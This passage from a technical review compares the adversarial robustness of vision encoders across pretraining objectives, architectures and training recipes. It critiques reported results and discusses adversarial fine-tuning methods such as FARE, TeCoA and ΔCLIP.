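| MoCo v3 | 42.4 | 33.4 | 45.1 |
| DINO | 25.7 | 51.0 | 57.9 |

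MoCo v3 leads DINO by 16.7 points when both are ResNets and trails it by 17.6 when both are small transformers. The effects of objective and architecture therefore don't simply add up, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two objectives is more robust without naming an architecture.

Developers usually train ResNets and transformers with different optimisers and schedules, so part of DINO's 25-point gain could come from the training recipe rather than the architecture.

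Çağatan and colleagues also write that the MoCo v3 transformer does worse than the ResNet despite being larger. It does worse on average over all 34 attacks (37.7% against 40.5%), but only because of universal perturbations. It does not do worse on PGD, as the table shows, or on average over per-image attacks (35.5% against 34.0%).

Some entries in the transformer results look wrong. At 1/255, the small DINO transformer scores 0.00% after 20 steps of PGD but 3.84% after 40. It scores 0.97% after a single step of FGSM, so one step of FGSM apparently lowered its score more than 40 steps of PGD. The small MoCo v3 transformer's score also rises with more steps, from 0.00% to 0.17%, as do the scores of MoCo v3 ResNets trained for 100 epochs (0.49% to 1.75%) and 300 epochs (0.09% to 1.22%).

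Small rises in accuracy can happen by chance or because of a badly chosen step size. All eight of the main ResNets gain 0.1 to 0.3 points between 20 and 40 steps at 0.25/255. A rise from zero to almost 4% is harder to explain. Perhaps the one-step and 20-step attacks on the small transformers used a larger budget by mistake. If they stayed within 1/255, zero is the right figure. The small DINO transformer's accuracy at 1/255 could therefore be zero or a few percent, so comparing it with the ResNet's 0.14% is of little use.

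The universal attacks have a different problem. Three of them, all variants of a method called FFF, were designed for convolutional networks, and Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt them. These three leave every transformer within a point of its ordinary accuracy but reduce the DINO ResNet to between 16% and 59%. A fourth attack, ASV, reduces every transformer's accuracy to exactly chance. Without these four attacks, the small DINO transformer's lead over the DINO ResNet under universal perturbations shrinks from 4.2 points to 1.8.

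The reversal at 0.25/255 looks much safer. FGSM and both lengths of PGD agree on it, and the gaps are large.

### Three generations of MoCo

The three versions of MoCo all use a contrastive loss, but their training recipes differ. Çağatan and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50 version of MoCo v3 at three points in its training.

| Encoder | No attack | PGD, 0.25/255 | Mean, per-image attacks | Mean, universal attacks |
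|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6 | 17.9 | 20.6 | 13.9 |
| MoCo v2 | 67.7 | 24.0 | 24.6 | 41.2 |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 68.9 | 37.9 | 30.7 | 41.4 |
| MoCo v3, 300 epochs | 72.8 | 42.0 | 33.0 | 45.3 |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.6 | 42.4 | 34.0 | 47.8 |

Under PGD, the three versions in this family range from 17.9% to 42.4%, a wider spread than the 25.7% to 42.4% across the seven self-supervised objectives in the main comparison.

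The 100-epoch version of MoCo v3 is only about a point more accurate than MoCo v2 on ordinary images, but 13.9 points more accurate under PGD. Higher ordinary accuracy and training for 1,000 epochs therefore can't explain most of v3's advantage under PGD. Most of it must come from something else in the recipe, possibly the prediction network, the larger batches or the slightly different augmentations.

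Against universal perturbations, by contrast, MoCo v2 and the 100-epoch MoCo v3 are almost equally robust, and v3 does better only with further training. Çağatan and colleagues credit the prediction network with improving robustness to both kinds of attack, but for universal perturbations the extra training seems at least as good an explanation.

They also suggest that momentum (training with a slowly updated second encoder) helps MoCo v3 and BYOL. But MoCo v1, the weakest encoder in the table, and DINO, one of the weakest ResNets, use it too. Momentum alone can't explain these differences, though it may help in combination with something else.

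### Augmentation, batch size and training length

BYOL allows a closer comparison of training recipes, because its released versions include some trained with fewer augmentations and some with smaller batches. All five versions below are ResNet-50s trained with BYOL's loss.

| BYOL version | No attack | PGD, 0.25/255 | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 63.8 | 25.6 | 40% |
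| Only crops and colour changes | 69.2 | 30.9 | 45% |
| Batches of 128 | 69.7 | 35.3 | 51% |
| Batches of 512 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 52% |
| Standard | 74.6 | 39.6 | 53% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that augmentation and batch size have a limited effect on robustness to per-image attacks. This fits the average over 18 attacks, where the five versions lose between 56% and 60% of their accuracy, but that average includes the attacks that barely work on any encoder. Under PGD, the versions differ by up to 14 points, which is most of the gap between the weakest and strongest of the seven self-supervised objectives.

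Better encoders might simply keep more because they start with more, but that isn't the whole story. The version with only crops and colour changes and the version with batches of 128 are almost equally accurate on ordinary images, and they differ by 4.5 points under attack. These results also lend some support to Huang and colleagues' suspicion that MoCo v3 owes its robustness to strong augmentations. (The checkpoints may differ in training length as well, so the comparison with the standard version is less clean than the comparisons among the other four.)

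Whether augmentation counts as a confounding factor is debatable. Removing colour augmentation from BYOL changes the encoder's task, even though the loss formula stays the same.

Training length matters too. Between 100 and 800 epochs, SwAV's accuracy under PGD rose steadily from 18.9% to 26.5%, while its ordinary accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. The gain under PGD is slightly larger than MoCo v3's lead over the supervised ResNet at the same budget, which was the best evidence that training without labels helps.

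None of these changes produces useful robustness. At a budget of 1/255, after 40 steps, the five BYOL versions have an accuracy of between 0.5% and 1.1%, and the standard version has the lowest. SwAV's accuracy at that budget fell from 0.3% to 0.1% as training went on.

### More labelled data

Liu and colleagues used AutoAttack to test whether more data makes large supervised encoders more robust, as part of a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models. For each of 1,000 images, they searched for the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack succeeds, then plotted the share of images that a network still classifies correctly at each budget.

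Pretraining on ImageNet-21K made ViTs more robust and Swin transformers less robust. Liu and colleagues think this is because a ViT has fewer built-in assumptions about images, so it learns fewer misleading patterns when trained on more images. That's plausible, but their ViT was also poorly trained without the extra data. Pretraining raised ViT-B's accuracy on ordinary images from 75.8% to 84.6%, and Swin-B's only from 83.4% to 85.1%, so it isn't surprising that their robustness also responded differently.

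Accuracy on clean images did not predict robustness either. Among networks trained only on the smaller ImageNet-1k, several of the more accurate networks, including Swin-B, lost accuracy faster as the attack budget grew, while ViT was the most robust at larger budgets.

The benchmark also includes two self-supervised encoders. MoCo v3 was more robust than ordinary supervised training, and MAE was less robust, especially at larger perturbation budgets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the learning method and suggest that contrastive learning handles noise better. However, their MoCo v3 is a ResNet-50 and their MAE is a ViT. Because the ranking of MoCo v3 and DINO reverses between those two architectures, this contrast is little evidence about the objectives. The comparison of MoCo v3 with a supervised ResNet-50 is more useful, because it provides the missing AutoAttack result for the MoCo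 v3 encoder.

Liu and colleagues found that adversarial images transfer less easily between convolutional networks and transformers than between networks of similar design. So when images made to fool one encoder fail on another that differs in both objective and architecture, the cause may be the architecture rather than the objective.

### Results from *Battle of the Backbones*

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared public encoders across more than 1,500 training runs. It focused mostly on ordinary accuracy, but its appendix includes an adversarial test on ImageNet that used 20-step PGD at stated budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, without AutoAttack. The accuracies without an attack match those of the paper's fine-tuned networks, so the adversarial results are evidently also from fine-tuned networks.

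| Architecture | Pretraining | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels, ImageNet-1k | 79.2 | 27.1 | 9.5 |
| ViT-B | Labels, ImageNet-21k | 84.5 | 23.0 | 6.9 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 85.2 | 47.9 | 28.4 |
| ViT-B | MAE | 83.4 | 50.9 | 31.7 |
| ViT-B | DINO | 83.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3 | 82.9 | 55.4 | 39.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Labels, ImageNet-1k | 83.9 | 55.3 | 37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Labels, ImageNet-21k | 85.9 | 53.8 | 34.1 |

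The architecture matters as much as the objective here. The ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1k labels keeps 27.1% at the smaller budget. Replacing the labels with MoCo v3 adds 28 points, and so does keeping the labels and replacing the ViT with a convolutional ConvNeXt.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks and self-supervised encoders are more robust. The claim about self-supervised encoders fits their results, since the supervised version was the least robust for every architecture they tested with both kinds of training. The claim about convolutional networks holds mainly for supervised networks, and the most robust network in the table is a ViT.

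More labelled data lowered robustness in both architectures and in a smaller ViT, where it fell from 21.2% to 16.5%. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' finding that ImageNet-21K helps ViTs. The two groups' ImageNet-21K ViT-Bs have nearly the same ordinary accuracy and may even be the same checkpoint, so the disagreement could come from their baselines, whose ordinary accuracies differ more (79.2% and 75.8%). The attacks also differ, and AutoAttack is more reliable.

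Neither study settles what happens at the scale of ViT-22B. The largest ViT in Liu and colleagues' benchmark has about 290 million parameters.

### Why MAE does better there

MAE came last in Huang and colleagues' comparison, but here it ranks third among six ViT-Bs and keeps 31.7% at 2/255. If this figure and MoCo v3's 39.5% were right, they would be the best evidence yet against the view that every standard objective fails under a strong attack.

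Goldblum and colleagues' results are hard to believe. They report 50.9% accuracy for a fine-tuned MAE attacked at a stated budget of 1/255, but PGD at that budget left a similar model with 1.9% in both Huang and colleagues' and Çağatan and colleagues' tests.

A difference in units could explain most of this. Before an ImageNet classifier processes an image, it usually subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides the result by about 0.226, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attack adds its perturbation after this step, a change of 1/255 corresponds to only

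$$0.226 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx \frac{0.23}{255}$$

in the actual image. The results of Goldblum and colleagues do look much more like other people's results at a quarter of a pixel level than at a whole one:

| Encoder | Goldblum and colleagues, "1/255" | Çağatan and colleagues, 0.25/255 | Çağatan and colleagues, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-B | 50.9 | 45.3 | 1.9 |
| DINO ViT-B | 53.6 | 57.9 | 8.4 |
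| MoCo v3 ViT-B | 55.4 | 45.1 | 1.1 |
| VICReg ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 42.6 | 1.2 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 35.8 | 25.9 | 0.1 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 28.8 | 35.4 | 0.3 |

Çağatan and colleagues used 40 steps for these figures. MAE is the fairest comparison because both groups fine-tuned it, whereas the other encoders in the last two columns had only a linear layer on top. The explanation is an inference from the numbers and could be checked against the code that Goldblum and colleagues released. It also doesn't fully account for the results. If it is right, Goldblum and colleagues' 2/255 would correspond to about 0.45/255, but Huang and colleagues' MAE kept only 14.3% under PGD at 0.5/255, less than half of 31.7%.

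The rankings in the two comparisons of ViT-Bs also differ, but less than they seem to, because only MoCo v3, MAE and supervised training appear in both. MoCo v3 is more robust than MAE in both, so the main disagreement is whether MAE is more or less robust than a supervised network.

Differences between the supervised networks probably explain much of that. Goldblum and colleagues trained theirs from scratch and reached 79.2% on ordinary images, against 81.8% for the one Huang and colleagues used. Other supervised ViT-Bs ranged from 8.8% to 27.5% under PGD at 1/255. An encoder's rank can therefore change just because it is compared with a different network. MAE did worse than supervised training in both sets of AutoAttack results, Huang and colleagues' tests and Liu and colleagues' benchmark, so that ordering seems more likely to be correct.

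The fine-tuning recipe could also play a part. In *Battle of the Backbones*, Goldblum and colleagues found that MAE needed a learning rate ten times as high as CLIP's to reach its best ordinary accuracy. Huang and colleagues suspected that high learning rates during fine-tuning contribute to MAE's fragility. If they are right, the higher rate should have hurt MAE's robustness in Goldblum's comparison. Nobody has tested this by fine-tuning the same MAE at several learning rates and attacking each version.

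### What a controlled comparison must hold fixed

A fair test of objectives would require training every encoder from scratch on the same images, with the same architecture, patch size, image size and amount of computation. Training for the same number of epochs wouldn't equalize computation, because MAE's encoder processes only a quarter of the patches in each image, while DINO processes several crops of it.

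All the encoders should use the same readout and be tested with the same attack, AutoAttack, at several budgets from 0.25/255 to 4/255 on the original image's pixel scale. Each objective also needs several training runs, because with a single checkpoint per objective, a real difference of a few points can't be distinguished from chance.

It is fairer to tune the learning rate separately for each objective, with searches of equal size, as Goldblum and colleagues did for fine-tuning. A single rate would favour whichever objective it happened to suit. No choice of augmentations is perfectly fair, because view-matching methods depend on augmentation and masked image modelling mostly doesn't. A sensible compromise would be to train with each objective twice, once with its usual augmentations and once with a common set.

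Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the objective, since it matched nearly everything but the loss and repeated each run. But it used tiny images and compared only ordinary supervised training with two contrastive losses, so it provides little evidence about DINO, MAE or CLIP.

On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues' comparison of MAE, BEiT and PeCo is the best candidate for isolating the effect of the objective, although BEiT's tokenizer was trained on extra images. Comparing standard MAE with their version that uses a perceptual loss isolates the objective better, except that this loss requires a second trained network.

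Çağatan and colleagues had to use the checkpoints that developers had released, so the encoders in their main comparison also differ in training recipe. Judging by their BYOL results, these differences can shift scores by 14 points at the perturbation budget that best separates the encoders. For image-text training, comparing CapPa with its matched contrastive model would isolate the effect of the objective much better.

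## What adversarial training adds to the same encoders

Researchers can apply adversarial training to a finished encoder without changing its architecture or its original training data. They can then compare the same encoder before and after, a comparison that most tests of pretraining objectives lack, and use the change in robustness to judge how much the differences between those objectives matter.

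### The min-max loss

Adversarial training minimises the average of each image's worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert x'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y_i\big)$$

Each training step approximates the inner maximum with a short PGD attack on the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies this to CLIP using the names of the ImageNet classes. If $v_c$ is the text feature vector for class $c$, the loss for an image with label $y$ is

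$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{x'}\ -\log\frac{e^{t\cos(f(x'),\,v_y)}}{\sum_c e^{t\cos(f(x'),\,v_c)}}$$

This is the ordinary label loss on CLIP's text-matching scores, computed under attack. (The published formulas leave out the scale $t$. Without it, the correct class could never get a probability above 0.7% among 1,000 classes, so the code presumably includes it.)

FARE uses no labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original encoder and trains the new one to give attacked images the features that the copy gives the clean ones:

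$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{x'}\ \lVert f(x')-f_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Schlarmann and colleagues, who introduced FARE, see two problems with TeCoA. It trains with only 1,000 class names, so it can distort the features of everything else. It also doesn't constrain the length of the feature vector, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, but a language model connected to the encoder uses that length.

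FARE avoids both problems. The unaltered image is one of the permitted versions $x'$, so a low loss also means the new encoder's features for clean images are close to the old encoder's. Existing text encoders and language models should therefore still work with it. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an image's features move by a distance $d$, their cosine similarity to any text changes by at most $2d/\lVert f_0(x)\rVert_2$. For a feature vector of length 10 that moves by 0.5, the limit is 0.1.

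Both methods need little computation compared with pretraining. Two epochs on ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per batch, took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* combines the two ideas by adding a contrastive loss to FARE's loss. The contrastive loss pulls an attacked image towards its own full caption and away from the most similar other caption in the batch. The paper reports better robustness than FARE in classification, captioning and question answering.

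### Before and after on the two-choice task

FARE needs only an image encoder, so Croce and colleagues could apply it to DINO and DINOv2 as well as CLIP. They trained at 4/255 and tested every encoder on the two-choice NIGHTS task with the same 100-step APGD attack. The last column shows results for attacks that change the image by a Euclidean length of at most 3, a kind of attack the encoders were not trained against.

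| Encoder | Extra training | No attack | 4/255 | Length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | None | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| | TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | None | 85.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | FARE | 90.6 | 71.5 | 65.5 |
| | TeCoA | 91.9 | 79.4 | 77.1 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | None | 90.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| | FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | None | 85.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
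| | FARE | 88.4 | 70.3 | 65.7 |

The robustness seems real. The FARE ConvNeXt's accuracy stayed at 74.3% when the number of attack steps rose from 100 to 1,000, and Square Attack caused no further errors with 5,000 queries per image.

Guessing scores 50% on this task, though, so 74.3% is less impressive than the rise from zero makes it seem. On BAPPS, the older two-choice collection, adversarially trained encoders still do worse than guessing. At 4/255, the FARE ConvNeXt scores 19.0%, the FARE DINO 23.7% and the best TeCoA encoder 29.2%.

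Unusually, accuracy without an attack also rose. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses fragile features, and that the remaining features are closer to those people use to judge similarity.

### The cost in accuracy on other tasks

Adversarial training lowers accuracy when CLIP classifies images by matching them to text. The ConvNeXt-B results below come from Croce and colleagues, and the ViT-L/14 results from Schlarmann and colleagues. Both groups trained at 4/255 and attacked the models with the first two parts of AutoAttack.

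| CLIP encoder | Extra training | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, no attack | 13 other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.8 | 0.0 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| | FARE | 62.6 | 23.4 | 60.2 | 28.4 |
| | TeCoA | 67.1 | 35.3 | 56.2 | 31.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| | FARE | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |
| | TeCoA | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |

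TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, but its training used ImageNet labels. On the other 13 datasets, TeCoA lowers the ViT-L/14's ordinary accuracy by 19 points and FARE lowers it by 12. The difference is largest for recognizing car models, where accuracy falls from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and to 37.9% with TeCoA. On satellite images, both methods reduce accuracy from 62.6% to about 20%.

One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, adds nothing useful to the average. It has two classes of tissue image, and the FARE encoder scores 50.0% without an attack and 50.2% with one, about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, the two methods have nearly equal average robust accuracy (31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA).

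Training against a smaller budget reduces ordinary accuracy less. FARE trained at 2/255 keeps 67.0% ordinary accuracy on the 13 datasets, but only 20.5% under attack at 4/255.

Schlarmann and colleagues also put the FARE encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language model. LLaVA's score on questions about photographs fell from 74.5 to 68.3 without an attack and rose from 0.0 to 30.5 under attack at 4/255. Its score on a test of whether an object is in the picture also fell, from 84.5 to 76.3. The benefit is clearest when the attacker wants a particular output. A 10,000-step attack at 4/255 produced the chosen text in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP encoder and in none with the FARE encoder.

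### The gain compared with the gap between objectives

Without adversarial training, the encoders differ by at most 1.1 points on NIGHTS at 4/255. FARE adds 65 to 74 points to each of the six encoders that Croce and colleagues report, which is about 60 times the largest gap between standard objectives. That ratio depends heavily on the budget, because standard objectives differ much more at 0.25/255.

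The gap at 4/255 is larger on DTD, the texture dataset. Huang and colleagues' MAE with a perceptual loss kept 11.2% accuracy there, 6.0 points more than their ordinary MAE. FARE raised the CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.0% to 17.3%, or to 11.7% when trained at 2/255. So the best encoder without adversarial training roughly matches the weaker of the two FARE encoders on textures. The comparison is loose because Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on DTD and used the full AutoAttack, while CLIP classified images only by matching them to text.

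### A less encouraging result for DINO

Kowalczuk and colleagues got much less from adversarial fine-tuning. Their DINO ViT-B/16, fine-tuned with DeACL, stayed weak against attacks on the task itself at 8/255. Under these attacks, accuracy on STL10 rose from 0% to 23%, where guessing would give 10%. The segmentation score on PASCAL VOC rose only from 0 to 2 under attack, and fell from 56 to 51 without one. The depth estimation error under attack barely changed, from 1.79 to 1.71.

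They suspect that the method works only when the test images resemble the ones used for fine-tuning, since STL10 comes from ImageNet. That can't be a general limit on adversarial fine-tuning, because the FARE ViT-L/14 keeps 34.6% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 after training on ImageNet alone. The larger budget probably explains part of the difference. But Croce and colleagues tested their robust DINO only by comparing features between images, so it might also do badly at segmentation or depth estimation.

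### Adversarial pretraining from the start

Two epochs on ImageNet might be too little training on too narrow a dataset. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-type model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the beginning. The attack changes the images in a batch so that they match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match them to the correct ones anyway. The text encoder had already been trained on clean data and stayed frozen.

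ΔCLIP's training started with small images and weak attacks to save computation. The model trained on about 5.1 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels with two PGD steps, then 512 million at 224 by 224 with three steps, and finally 128 million at 336 by 336 with four. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last.

Wang and colleagues attacked ΔCLIP and the earlier ViT-L/14 models on the same 1,000 random images from each dataset, at 4/255:

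| Encoder | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked | Cars, no attack | Cars, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 70.8 | 35.4 | 63.8 | 12.7 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 8.5 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 91.7 | 88.0 |

ΔCLIP's accuracy on cars supports the suspicion that fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits. But ΔCLIP scores 5.0% under attack on the ten-class satellite dataset, which is worse than random guessing.

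It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from starting earlier, because ΔCLIP also uses a larger model (ViT-H/14), different training images with partly synthetic captions, and CoCa's captioning loss. Wang and colleagues say the captioning loss helped in early experiments, both with and without an attack, but don't give figures. They also didn't train the same model without attacks, so we don't know how much adversarial training lowered its ordinary accuracy.

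The 60.0% is within sampling error of the 62.3% that Liu and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained Swin-L, also on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, but only the Swin-L was tested with the full AutoAttack. The current record is at least around 60% and may well be higher. The AdvXL encoders, for example, combine adversarial pretraining on web data with adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet.

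### Text or scale

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested AdvXL and several other encoders inside LLaVA. It concludes that large-scale adversarial pretraining on images with text is the critical factor, and that scale with images alone is not enough. These are captioning scores (CIDEr) under the paper's strongest attack:

| Vision encoder | Adversarial training | No attack | 8/255 |
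|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 121.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | Short fine-tuning on ImageNet | 108.7 | 17.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels only | 77.3 | 11.3 |
| AdvXL-H | Web images and text, then ImageNet labels | 106.3 | 43.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web images and text | 120.3 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Web images and text | 122.7 | 57.2 |

There is good evidence that scaling up adversarial training improves robustness. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the FARE encoder, but it scores about three times as high under attack and almost as high on unattacked images.

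The evidence for text is much weaker. The ViT-B/16 is the only encoder in the table trained without text, but it is also smaller and was trained only on ImageNet, so its results can't show the effect of adversarial training without text on web-scale data. Testing that would require adversarially training a large encoder with, for example, the DINOv2 loss.

AdvXL-H scores 13 points lower under attack than AdvXLCLIP-H, which skipped the final training stage on ImageNet labels. This fits the TeCoA results, where training on one set of labels also made the encoder less useful elsewhere.

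The paper also reports adversarial training on the language side of LLaVA. This training failed with an undefended CLIP, but starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised average question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. Captioning improved by about two points, but only if the encoder stayed frozen. Updating the encoder as well made captioning under attack worse than with no adversarial training at this stage.

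### Whether the starting objective still matters

Croce and colleagues provide the best evidence on what adversarial training adds, because they applied the same FARE training to CLIP and DINO encoders that both use the ViT-B/16 architecture. The table shows scores under attack. Paris is an image-retrieval dataset of landmark photographs, and the last row gives the share of unsafe images that the nearest-neighbour filter still recognised.

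| Test | CLIP before | CLIP after | DINO before | DINO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS, 4/255 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 1.1 | 72.2 |
| NIGHTS, length 3 | 0.0 | 65.5 | 1.3 | 73.2 |
| BAPPS, 4/255 | 0.1 | 19.3 | 0.1 | 23.7 |
| Paris retrieval, 4/255 | 2.8 | 55.9 | 4.8 | 54.0 |
| Unsafe-image filter, 8/255 | 4.0 | 74.4 | 12.7 | 67.1 |

The starting objective makes little consistent difference. DINO leads by 0.7 points on NIGHTS under the perturbation limit used in training, and by 7.7 points when the limit is on Euclidean length instead. After further fine-tuning on NIGHTS with LoRA, the larger lead shrinks to 0.6 points.

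CLIP leads on the filter mostly because it is more accurate even without an attack. The FARE-trained CLIP then recognises 94.8% of unsafe images, and the FARE-trained DINO 84.4%. Under attack, both keep nearly 80% of that accuracy, and in the Paris retrieval test both keep about 94%. This makes sense because FARE trains each encoder to copy its own original features, including their strengths and weaknesses.

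The choice of adversarial loss matters at least as much. Using TeCoA instead of FARE on the same CLIP model adds 7.9 points on NIGHTS at 4/255 and 11.6 points under the length limit.

CLIP and DINO also differ in their training data. DINO learned from ImageNet, which FARE then reused, while this CLIP learned from two billion web images. DINO's lead under the length limit could therefore come from its familiarity with ImageNet rather than from self-distillation. Croce and colleagues didn't apply FARE to an MAE, a SigLIP or an encoder trained on captions, so the evidence covers only contrastive training and self-distillation.
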